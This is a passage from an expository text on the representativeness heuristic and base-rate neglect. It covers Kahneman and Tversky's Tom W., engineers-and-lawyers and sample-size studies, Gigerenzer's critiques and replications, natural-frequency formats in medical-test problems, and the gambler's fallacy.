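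The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same description. They were told that a psychologist had written it when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, such as asking someone what they see in an inkblot. They then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one. In the table, a lower rank means more similar or more likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
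| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Judged likelihood correlated at 0.97 with similarity and at −0.65 with the estimated share of students in each field. The second correlation was negative because Kahneman and Tversky had written the description to fit the smaller fields, so anyone who went by similarity would rank the larger ones low. It does not mean that people thought small fields were more likely in general.

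Using separate groups kept one judgment from influencing another. Someone who had just ranked the fields by similarity might have repeated the ranking when asked about likelihood, and someone who had just estimated the size of each field might have been more likely to take size into account. The similarity ranking was therefore an independent prediction of the psychology students' likelihood ranking, and it would have failed if they had placed the large fields higher than the similarity group did.

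The psychology students could have weighed the base rates and still ranked the fields this way. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education. By the first group's estimates, the prior odds against this were 20 to 7, or about 3 to 1. The ranking is therefore correct if the description is more than about three times as likely to fit a computer science student as one in humanities or education, which isn't absurd if the description is accurate.

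But the students did not trust the description. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how often someone could use projective tests to pick the right field out of nine, the median answer was 23%. By the first group's estimates, a person who ignored the tests and always picked humanities and education would be right 20% of the time. Evidence that weak does not seem to justify ignoring the size of the fields.

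A follow-up with short descriptions of five ninth-grade boys gave similar results. For every boy, judged likelihood correlated with similarity at 0.88 or higher. Its correlation with base rates ranged from −0.35 to 0.62, depending on whether the fields that fit the boy were small or large. For a sixth student, about whom people were told nothing, the correlation with base rates was 0.74. People knew roughly how large the fields were, and used this knowledge when they had no other information.

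Kahneman and Tversky also told 55 people in the follow-up that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and told another 50 that they are right about 27% of the time. The second group should have relied more on base rates, but their rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates than the first group's. They were less confident, giving their first choice a 56% chance of being right on average, compared with 70% in the first group. A later review, *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, argues that this pattern is common, and that people may leave base rates and the quality of the evidence out of a probability judgment but consider them when asked how confident they are. The review therefore treats the neglect of base rates as a separate phenomenon from judging by resemblance.

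The correlation of 0.97 is between group averages, so it doesn't show that every student judged by similarity. Kahneman points out in his Nobel lecture that the average ranks were far apart, which could happen only if most people largely agreed. But he and Tversky had already given up the strongest version of their claim by 1981, when they wrote that most of the data supported a "more moderate hypothesis", that judgments of probability are highly sensitive to representativeness but don't depend on it completely.

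### One problem, two heuristics

Representativeness and availability can lead to opposite answers to the same question, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1973 with two versions of a probability problem.

In the path version, 73 people saw a diagram with six rows, each containing five X's and one O. A path runs from the top row to the bottom and passes through one symbol in each row. People estimated what percentage of all possible paths contain six X's, what percentage contain five X's and one O, and so on. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 paths with six X's. There are 6 × 5⁵ = 18,750 with five X's and one O, because the O can be in any of the six rows. But 54 people thought paths with six X's were more common, and only 13 thought the opposite.

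In the card version, six players each receive a card from a well-shuffled deck in which five-sixths of the cards are marked X and the rest O. People estimated how often all six players get an X, how often five do, and so on. The probabilities are the same as for the paths, but this time 71 of 82 people correctly thought that five X's and one O would be more common than six X's.

Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this difference. The diagram shows individual paths, and a path of all X's is easier to trace because each row has more X's than O's. The card problem gives the proportion of X's in the deck, which five X's and one O match exactly, but it mentions no individual outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people tend to use availability when a problem emphasizes individual cases and representativeness when it emphasizes general features. Here, representativeness led to the right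 answer.

The experiment shows that the wording changed how people approached the problem, but it is weaker evidence about which approaches they used. Nobody measured how easy the paths were to trace or how well each set of cards seemed to match the deck. Someone who noticed that X is the best guess in every row might have chosen six X's without any feeling of ease. Someone else might have worked out that five-sixths of six players is five.

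### Answering an easier question

The 1974 article described three heuristics without defining what a heuristic of judgment is. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed attribute substitution as a mechanism for both availability and representativeness. A person who wants to judge one thing, the target attribute, instead judges something related that comes to mind more easily, the heuristic attribute, and gives the result as the answer.

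In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of being asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year. Someone relying on availability may answer by judging how easily quick breakups come to mind. With Tom W., people answered a question about likelihood as if it were about similarity.

The theory implies three conditions for substitution:

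1. The target attribute is hard to assess.
2. A related attribute comes to mind easily.
3. The person does not notice the switch and correct it.

The second condition is often met because people assess some things automatically, including similarity, how pleasant something is and how easily it comes to mind. The third is met more often than one might expect. Frederick told students that a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked the price of the ball. Half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

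On this account, people who substitute one attribute for another still understand the question. Kahneman compares them to people looking at a picture of two horses in a scene with depth. The horses are the same size on the page, but one seems farther away and therefore larger. People who report that it is larger on the page know the difference between the size of an image and the size of a horse, but they have no separate impression of the size on the page to report.

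Attribute substitution applies to much more than probability. In a study by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, students said how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman argues that the dating question brought to mind a feeling about that part of life, which students then used to judge their overall happiness. Attribute substitution also covers the affect heuristic, but not anchoring, the third heuristic of 1974, because an anchor brings to mind a particular value of the target attribute rather than replacing that attribute with another.

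A close correlation between two judgments is not enough to show that people substituted one for the other. In a study by Tversky and Koehler, people's estimates of the home team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games correlated at 0.99 with ratings of the teams' relative strength. But relative strength is a sensible basis for predicting a game, and Kahneman accepts that people might reasonably think the question is asking about it. The Tom W. study is more convincing because judging by similarity gave a different answer from a sound estimate of probability.

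### The charge of vagueness

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that heuristics such as representativeness are too vague to explain anything. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he wrote that they "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when people use each one or how it works, and too much because a researcher can find one to fit almost any result after the fact. For example, researchers can attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness, and excessive weight on base rates to anchoring on them and adjusting too little. Gigerenzer separately objected to the standards by which Kahneman and Tversky counted answers as errors.

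Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness "can be assessed experimentally" and so does not need to be defined in advance. Researchers can ask one group how well various outcomes fit a description and use the answers to predict another group's judgments of probability.

The Tom W. study supports this reply, because the similarity ranking gave a precise prediction that could have proved false. The birth-order problem shows the risk of having no such test, since representativeness seemed to explain the original answers well until Leong and colleagues swapped the orders.

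But measuring similarity answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't explain why people find one thing similar to another or predict when they will rely on similarity. The 1973 rule about individual cases and general features and the three conditions for substitution help with that prediction, but they are hard to apply in advance unless researchers can also measure how easily an attribute comes to mind. Kahneman suggests some ways to do this. For example, people should take longer to judge a less accessible attribute, and having to remember a string of digits at the same time should interfere more with their judgment. He concedes that there is no general theory of what makes a thought accessible.

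Gigerenzer accepted that researchers can begin with measurements, but thought that after 25 years they should have a model of the process. He wrote that a theory can fail by being wrong or indeterminate, and that the second may be worse, because nobody can disprove or improve an indeterminate theory.

### Putting representativeness into a formula

One formal model of similarity was already available. In 1977, Tversky had proposed that the similarity of one thing to another depends on the features they share and the features that only one of them has:

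similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

The weights θ, α and β depend on the task, and more noticeable features count for more. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. This fits how people talk about representativeness, since they say that a sample represents a population but not the reverse.

The formula also shows how similarity can break the rules of probability. Suppose that every weight is 1 and every feature counts equally. A blue square shares no features with "circle", has two features that "circle" lacks (blue and square) and lacks one that "circle" has (circular), so its similarity is 0 − 2 − 1 = −3. It shares one feature with "blue circle", and each has one feature that the other lacks, so the similarity is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding "blue" to the description increases the similarity, although a shape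 can't be more likely to be a blue circle than to be a circle. The formula also leaves out base rates. However, researchers still have to decide which features count and how much, so they keep some of the freedom that Gigerenzer complained about.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, started from a different question, what makes something a good example of a category or process. Their answer was that a good example is strong evidence for that category or process over the alternatives:

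representativeness = log [P(example if the hypothesis is true) / P(example if an alternative is true)]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. Five tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to come up HHTHT or HHHHH, at 1 in 32 each. But if the alternative is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, HHTHT is about 4.3 times as likely with the fair coin as with the biased one, while HHHHH is about 19 times as likely with the biased one. HHTHT is therefore much more representative of a fair coin than HHHHH is. On this view, people who say so are mistaken only if they conclude that HHTHT is also more likely to occur. The ratio depends on which alternatives people have in mind, so a test of the model has to specify them.

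Tversky and Kahneman had similarly suggested in 1983 that an attribute represents a class when it is much more common in that class than in a relevant comparison class. Most people in one group said that being divorced more than four times is more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. But a large majority of another group said that voting Democratic is more common among Hollywood actresses. This supports the claim that people can tell representativeness from frequency, and shows that they don't always substitute one for the other.

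*Stereotypes* (Bordalo and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a model of stereotypes. In the model, a trait represents a group to the extent that it is relatively more common there than in a comparison group, and people overestimate how common representative traits are. One example is the belief that Florida is full of old people. Suppose 20% of Floridians and 15% of other Americans are 65 or older. A simple version of the model multiplies each age group's true share of Florida's population by the ratio of that share to the same age group's share elsewhere, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

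| Age | Florida | Elsewhere | Ratio | Florida share × ratio | Predicted belief about Florida |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 or older | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 26.7 | 26% |
| Under 65 | 80% | 85% | 0.94 | 75.3 | 74% |

Being old is more representative of Floridians than being young, although four out of five Floridians are younger than 65. People would overestimate the share of older Floridians but would still know that most are younger, much as people knew that more actresses vote Democratic than divorce repeatedly. The stereotype is also partly true, because Florida has a larger share of older people than the country as a whole.

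The model predicts that beliefs about a group depend on which group people compare it with, a prediction that could easily be wrong. If people compared Florida with a retirement community where 30% of residents are 65 or older, the ratio for older people would fall to 0.67, and the predicted belief about Florida's share of older residents would drop from 26% to 13%, even though Florida itself hadn't changed. Bordalo and colleagues report that beliefs depended on the comparison group in this way, both in laboratory experiments with artificial groups and in data on beliefs about political groups.

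These formulas answer much of Gigerenzer's objection, because each can be tested and proved wrong, but they don't all measure the same thing. The last two use a likelihood ratio, which can't by itself explain why a robin is a more representative bird than a chicken. Robins and chickens are always birds, so both are perfect evidence for the category. Tversky's formula can explain the difference, because a robin shares more features with other birds than a chicken does. Researchers who explain a judgment by representativeness therefore have to say which kind they mean and measure it separately from the judgment.

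## Ignoring how common a category is

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common a category is once one has a description of the individual case. The Tom W. study left some doubt about whether people do this, because its result depends on how strong the evidence was. In the same 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky reported an experiment in which the strength of the evidence doesn't matter.

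### Thirty engineers and seventy lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had tested and interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. Another 86 people read that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups saw the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100. Half of each group gave the probability that each man was an engineer and the other half the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

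Let R be the likelihood ratio for a description, comparing engineers with lawyers. By Bayes' rule:

odds of an engineer, with 70 engineers = 70/30 × R

odds of an engineer, with 30 engineers = 30/70 × R

Dividing the first line by the second removes R:

(70/30) / (30/70) = 49/9 = 5.44

The first group's odds should therefore be 5.44 times the second group's, whether the man sounds like an engineer, a lawyer or neither. This assumes only that both groups treat any given description as equally strong evidence. The table applies the calculation to three possible answers.

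| Answer with 30 engineers | As odds | Odds × 5.44 | Matching answer with 70 engineers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.43 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 50% | 1 | 5.44 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 49 | 98% |

On average, people put the probability that the man described was an engineer at 50% when there were 30 engineers and at 55% when there were 70. Going by these averages, the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. This small effect was statistically significant, so people did not ignore the base rate completely. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man picked at random and gave no description of him, people used the base rate correctly, typically answering 30% and 70%.

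The 5-point difference makes the error look somewhat worse than it was, because the correct answers for the two groups are close together when a description strongly suggests an engineer (see the last row of the table). But this doesn't explain the answers about Dick, a 30-year-old married man without children, able, motivated, well liked and likely to succeed. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to reveal nothing about his profession, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1, which makes the correct answers 30% and 70%. The median answer was 50% in both groups.

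People who judge by resemblance would be expected to say 50%, since Dick resembles an engineer about as much as a lawyer. Some people may also have said 50% to mean they had no idea, but they had just as little idea about the man with no description, and for him they used the numbers of engineers and lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people treat worthless evidence differently from no evidence.

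Kahneman and Tversky did not expect people to ignore base rates on every question. When people judge how likely a student is to win a fellowship, for example, they probably have no stereotype of a winner. They may think of winners as everyone above some level of ability, and the percentage of students who win helps show where that level is. Kahneman and Tversky also expected very high or very low base rates to have some effect even when people have clear stereotypes.

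### Predictions that are too extreme

A similar error occurs when people predict a number, such as a grade. The less the evidence reveals about the outcome, the closer a prediction should stay to the average. In the simplest case, the rule is:

predicted distance from the average outcome = correlation × distance of the evidence from its own average

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose grades at an officer training school average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and scores on an entrance assessment correlate at 0.3 with those grades. A candidate scores two standard deviations above average on the assessment, higher than about 98% of candidates. The best prediction is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the average grade, or 76. Someone who predicts 90 is assuming that the assessment predicts grades perfectly. Candidates with very high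 scores are usually able, but they have usually also had some luck on the day, and that luck won't carry over to their grades. Statisticians call this movement back toward the average "regression to the mean."

Officers on an Israeli army selection board made almost exactly this mistake. They assessed candidates over several days and predicted the final grade of each successful one. They knew from research that such predictions correlated with the real grades at only about 0.2 to 0.4, so their predictions should have varied much less than the grades did. Yet across more than 200 cases, the predicted grades were spread out almost exactly like the real ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures. They may have thought a set of predictions should look like a set of real grades, in which case they need not have overrated the evidence about any one candidate.

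Kahneman and Tversky's experiments test the idea more directly by comparing predictions with evaluations. They gave people descriptions of first-year college students, supposedly written by a counselor after an interview. One group evaluated each description by estimating the percentage of the class whose descriptions showed more academic ability. Another group predicted where each student would rank in the class by grades at the end of the year. Predicting rank is much harder, so the predictions should have stayed closer to the middle. But when the descriptions consisted of five adjectives, the average standard deviation was 25.7 points for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions. With longer reports, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was significant. A general reluctance to give extreme answers would affect both groups, so the comparison allows for it.

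In another experiment, people predicted the grade averages of ten students, each from a single percentile score (the percentage of students who scored lower). One group learned that the score was the student's percentile for grades that year, so they only had to convert it to a grade average. A second group learned that it came from a test of mental concentration on which the same person could get quite different results depending on sleep and mood. A third group learned that it came from a test of humor that was only loosely related to grades. The standard deviations of the three groups' predictions were 0.91, 0.87 and 0.69 grade points, respectively.

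People moderated their predictions when the test measured humor rather than academic ability, but they still answered as if humor and grades correlated at about 0.70. They hardly moderated their predictions for the concentration test, even though they had been warned that it was unreliable. This fits the idea that they matched a high score on one measure of ability with a high score on another, since an unreliable score still looks like a sign of ability.

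Resemblance can also mislead people about how confident to be. Kahneman and Tversky had people predict grades from two pairs of tests, after telling them that every test predicted grades equally well. The tests in one pair were highly correlated with each other, while those in the other were not. The second test in a pair adds more information when it is uncorrelated with the first. But people were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair, probably because its scores usually agreed and gave a clearer picture of the student.

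People also have trouble recognizing regression to the mean. Instructors at a flight school followed psychologists' advice to praise pilots for good maneuvers, and noticed that the pilots usually did worse on the next attempt. They concluded that praise was harmful. But a pilot who has just flown exceptionally well will probably do worse next time whatever the instructor does. When Kahneman and Tversky asked graduate students in psychology how to respond to the instructors, none suggested regression, although all of them had studied it.

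A related question provides less convincing evidence. The same graduate students heard that someone had scored 140 on a standard intelligence test and gave a range they thought was 95% likely to contain the person's true score. Because very high scores are more often lucky than unlucky, the range should be centered somewhat below 140, but 73 of the 108 students centered it on 140. The size of the mistake depends on how much of the variation in scores reflects true differences. If nine-tenths does, the best guess is 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136, so these students were off by only four points.

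### Repeating the 1973 studies

Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, set out to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper. Their project is a registered report, which means reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. According to their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, they planned to recruit 800 people online and to use a stricter significance threshold than usual (0.005) because seven studies involve many comparisons. The figures in the 2024 manuscript come from randomly generated placeholder answers, so they are not evidence for or against the original results.

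In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had already repeated the study of engineers and lawyers with 97 students in Constance, Germany. They thought that people in the original study might not have taken the random draw seriously. As with Steve the librarian, the base rates apply only if the choice was random. Kahneman and Tversky had told people that it was, but had actually written the descriptions to fit or not fit a stereotype.

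About half of the German students read the original instructions. The rest saw ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the reverse. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, then the student drew one and read the description on it. Every sheet in an urn secretly had the same description, so that all students would judge the same six men. Four descriptions were of real engineers and lawyers, written by their friends, and the other two were of Jack and Dick.

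The table shows how many percentage points higher the average answer was with 70% engineers than with 30%. The last column gives the correct difference, by Bayes' rule, for the students who drew the sheets.

| Description | Students told of a random draw | Students who drew the sheets | Required by Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas | 16.7 | 23.0 | 29.6 |
| Peter | 15.7 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
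| Heinz | 2.3 | 14.4 | 25.0 |
| Jack | 9.9 | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| Klaus | 13.0 | 8.1 | 23.6 |
| Dick | 1.2 | 17.8 | 31.6 |
| Average | 9.8 | 17.3 | 27.4 |

Drawing the sheets nearly doubled the average effect of the base rate, and for Dick the effect rose from almost nothing to more than half of what it should have been. This supports the view that many people neglect base rates partly because they don't see why the numbers apply to the person they are judging. Outside the laboratory, the numbers often don't apply. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of guests at a dean's birthday party, who are not a random sample of the country.

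Even the students who only read about the draw showed an effect twice as large as Kahneman and Tversky had found. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to having used more ordinary descriptions. If a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the correct answers for the two groups are 80% and 43%. If it fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct answers are 99% and 93%, so the base rate makes little difference. This could explain the small average effect in Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 study, but not the answers about Dick.

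Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the order of the descriptions affects how people judge Dick. Someone who has just judged several men by their hobbies and politics may keep doing so even when a description is useless. In an earlier study by Ginosar and Trope, each person saw only one description, and the base rate had a large effect on judgments of Dick. Gigerenzer and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who saw Dick's description first, but each condition had only four such students and the result was not significant.

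They also asked the students to explain how they had reached their answers. About 41% said they had judged by similarity first and considered the base rate only if that did not settle the matter. Among students who were only told of the draw, 26% said they had used similarity alone, compared with 14% of those who drew the sheets. A few said they had used only the base rate, and their answers differed by the full 40 points. An average effect of 10 or 17 points therefore does not mean that each student gave the base rate a little weight.

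### How much weight people give to base rates

Gigerenzer later wrote that base-rate neglect "disappears" when people do the drawing themselves. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) correctly replied that his own results contradict this, because students gave the base rate too little weight for all six descriptions. They also cited experiments in which people drew numbered balls from a bingo cage and still underweighted base rates. But they accepted that people use base rates more when the numbers come after the description, when the numbers change from one question to the next, and when the researcher encourages them to think like statisticians. They concluded that people generally underweight stated base rates but don't ignore them.

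Gigerenzer and colleagues had stronger results with soccer. They gave German students the number of games a team had won in a 34-game season, along with the half-time score of one randomly chosen game, and asked how likely the team was to have won that game. The researchers could not distinguish the students' answers from those of someone following Bayes' rule. They think this is because fans do something similar every week, starting with an expectation and revising it as the game goes on.

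There is another possible reason. A team's record also shows how good the team is, and good teams win games because they are good. Tversky and Kahneman had found that people give a base rate more weight when they can see it as part of a cause. In their best-known example, a cab is involved in an accident at night, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. If 85% of the city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, the probability that the witness is right is:

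(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 41%

In another version, the city has equal numbers of green and blue cabs, but green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but people now pay more attention to the 85%, presumably because they infer from it that the green company's drivers are reckless. Representativeness can explain at least part of this effect. A reckless driver fits the story of an accident better than a careful one, so a causal base rate can change the resemblance, while the number of lawyers in a group doesn't change how much a person resembles a lawyer.

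Koehler (1996) reviewed this literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that people almost always use base rates. He found that people use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the description. This is compatible with Kahneman and Tversky's later summary, since people can use a base rate and still give it too little weight. The larger disagreement is about whether Bayes' rule was the right standard for these tasks, and Koehler doubted that it was for most of them.

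People can ignore a base rate even after seeing it for themselves. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and learned after each guess whether it was right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterward, when people estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

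### A medical test in percentages and in counts

Medical tests are the usual practical example of base rates. Suppose that 1% of women in a screening program have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer?

Suppose 1% of cases belong to a category, and a piece of evidence appears in 80% of those cases and 9.6% of the others. Most people find it very hard to work out how likely a case with that evidence is to belong to the category. The answer is about 7.8%. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 80/9.6, or about 8.3, gives posterior odds of about 8.3 to 99.

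The same facts are easier to handle as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

These are natural frequencies, counts that one could get by observing a single group of 1,000 women. Counts such as "80 of every 100 women with cancer" and "96 of every 1,000 women without it" are not natural frequencies, because they come from groups of arbitrary size and so leave out how common cancer is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that natural frequencies simplify the calculation and match the way people and animals gather information, one case after another.

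Natural frequencies clearly help people solve these problems. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) combined 90 effects from 30 papers. The mathematics educator Stefan Krauss and his co-authors report that, in the version published the next year, 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still got the wrong answer even with natural frequencies. The advantage was smaller when both formats included a diagram, or when the problem supplied only the numbers needed for the last step.

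Some of the reported benefit of natural frequencies may come from lenient scoring. Pighin (2016) criticized a study that would have accepted answers such as "12 out of 10,000", where 12 was the number of affected people who test positive and 10,000 was everyone tested. The correct denominator was the number of people who test positive. Natural frequencies may also help some people more than others, since *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning* presents evidence that people need a certain level of numerical skill to benefit from them.

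How the question is asked also matters. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that when the question referred to a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better answering with a probability than with a frequency, whichever format the data came in. Counts save work when they give the answer directly, but not when people first have to convert them.

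Representativeness probably doesn't cause most of the errors in this problem. The problem contains no personality sketch or stereotype, and it states the likelihoods as numbers, although a positive test may seem typical of someone with cancer. Someone who answers 80% may instead have confused the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test. Base-rate neglect also predicts answers that are too high, but some errors are in the other direction. Pighin describes comparing the true positives with everyone tested as a frequent mistake. In the breast cancer problem, it would give 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8%, which is far too low. A score of 4% correct therefore doesn't mean that 96% of people neglected the base rate.

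Switching to counts also doesn't change how much a positive test resembles cancer, so resemblance can't explain why more people then get the right answer. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, point to two simpler reasons: natural frequencies make it clear which groups are part of which, and they simplify the arithmetic. People don't even need to think about the base rate. Someone who forgets that 10 women have cancer and 990 don't can still get the right answer from the 8 and the 95 who test positive, because those counts already reflect how common cancer is.

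In the study with Jack and Dick, Kahneman and Tversky also stated the base rates as counts, 30 of one profession and 70 of the other, but people still gave them little weight. Nobody told people how many of the 30 engineers and how many of the 70 lawyers would fit Jack's description, so they had to judge that themselves, and the easiest thing to go by was how much he sounded like an engineer.

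## Expecting small samples and short runs to look typical

Sample size, like a base rate, affects probability but not resemblance. If the average man is shorter than 6 feet, a few tall men can easily raise the average of a group of ten above that height, but a group of 1,000 will almost never have so high an average. Yet Tversky and Kahneman report that people judged an average above 6 feet equally likely in samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 men.

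By the law of large numbers, a very large random sample will almost certainly look much like its population. Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued in *Belief in the law of small numbers* that people expect the same of small samples, although no law of small numbers exists.

### A survey of research psychologists

In 1969, Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 84 people trained in statistics at two psychology meetings. According to Kahneman and Frederick, the respondents included several people who had written statistics textbooks. One question described an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). Respondents estimated how likely it was that ten more people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result.

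The statistic z compares an effect with the amount of random variation one would expect, and it grows with the square root of the sample size. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment found, ten people will on average give:

expected z = 2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58

The second test is significant only if z is at least 1.645, so the chance of success is about 47%, or 48% after allowing for uncertainty about the true effect. The median answer from the 84 psychologists was 85%, which would be right only if the true effect were about 1.7 times as large as the one in the first experiment. Only 9 of them answered between 40% and 60%.

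Another question concerned a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and found one surprising, highly significant result among many inconclusive ones. Of 75 psychologists, 66 advised repeating the study before publishing, typically with 20 animals. A repeat of that size would have only slightly better than even odds of giving a significant result, even if the effect was real and as large as it had first seemed. The psychologists were then told that the student had tested 20 more animals and found a nonsignificant effect in the same direction. The most common advice, given by 30 of them, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups of animals. But the second effect was two-thirds as large as the first, and chance alone would produce at least that much difference between the groups about 60% of the time.

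Tversky and Kahneman thought this habit of explaining noise sustains the belief that small samples are typical, because researchers who find a cause for every discrepancy never learn how much samples vary. The belief also leads researchers to run studies that are too small. Tversky and Kahneman cite Jacob Cohen's finding that the studies in one volume of a psychology journal had, on average, a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Half a century later, the typical study of ease of recall had about the same chance.

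Tversky and Kahneman doubted that even drawing repeated samples would correct people's expectations. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker had some success with this kind of training. They showed samples of different sizes to 100 people from science and social science backgrounds. Participants got better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, and 38% said they had learned to wait for a larger sample before answering.

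The 1971 paper gives few details of its methods. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, called it "shockingly sparse" and knew of no replication. He was approving Hong and Feldman's plan for a registered report that would put similar questions to the general public and vary the sample sizes. In their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #410*, Hong and Feldman call this a "far" replication because they had to reword so much for people without statistical training. Such a study can test whether the belief is widespread, but not whether people with professional training hold it too, which was the more surprising part of the original claim.

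### Two hospitals

The best-known test of whether people consider sample size is about births. A town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. Over a year, which hospital records more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys?

In the small hospital, such a day requires at least 10 boys out of 15. Of the 32,768 equally likely orders in which 15 boys and girls could be born, 4,944 have that many:

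(3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 = 15%

For more than 60% of a day's births to be boys, the small hospital needs at least 10 boys out of 15, which has a probability of about 15%. The large hospital needs at least 28 out of 45, which has a probability of about 7%. The small hospital should therefore record about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25.

Of the 95 students Tversky and Kahneman asked, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the large hospital and 21 the small one. Tversky and Kahneman argue that most students expected no difference because "more than 60% boys" matches the population equally poorly whatever the number of births. The other students split evenly, which suggests that many who expected a difference had no clear idea of its direction.

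Ignoring sample size also distorts how people weigh evidence. Suppose an urn contains red and white balls, with two-thirds in one color and one-third in the other, and people have to judge which color is the majority. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. The odds are therefore 2³, or 8 to 1, for the first person and 2⁴, or 16 to 1, for the second. Most people think the first person has much stronger evidence, because 80% of that sample is red, compared with 60% of the other.

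A person who ignores sample size should trust small samples too much and large ones too little. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found both errors in two experiments that paid people for accuracy. People overestimated how often short series of coin tosses would be balanced, and underestimated how often long series would be close to half heads. This helps to explain why Edwards, whose participants saw many chips from a bag, found people too cautious, while Tversky and Kahneman found psychologists too confident.

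### Coins, roulette and the gambler's fallacy

People expect even six tosses of a coin to look fair and irregular. They think the sequence HTHTTH is more likely than HHHHTH, which seems to have too many heads, or HHHTTT, which looks too orderly. Each sequence has a probability of 1 in 64.

The first of these answers is defensible if people take the question to be about how many heads a sequence has. Twenty of the 64 possible sequences have three heads, as HTHTTH does, and only six have five, as HHHHTH does. The number of heads can't explain why people also think HHHTTT is less likely than HTHTTH, since both have three. A loose reading of the question could explain that answer only if people were comparing irregular sequences in general with orderly ones.

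People expect every part of a random sequence to look like the whole, which Tversky and Kahneman call local representativeness. Random sequences contain long runs more often than people expect. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the chance of getting the same result at least four times in a row is 77%.

The gambler's fallacy follows from the same expectation. After a long run of red at roulette, many people think black is due, because black would make the sequence look more like the output of a fair wheel. They treat chance as self-correcting. In an example from the 1971 paper, the average IQ of a city's eighth graders is 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 scores 150. Many people still expect the sample to average 100, as if the other 49 children would score low to make up for the first. Those 49 should still average 100, so the best estimate for the whole sample is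 (150 + 49 × 100) / 50 = 101.

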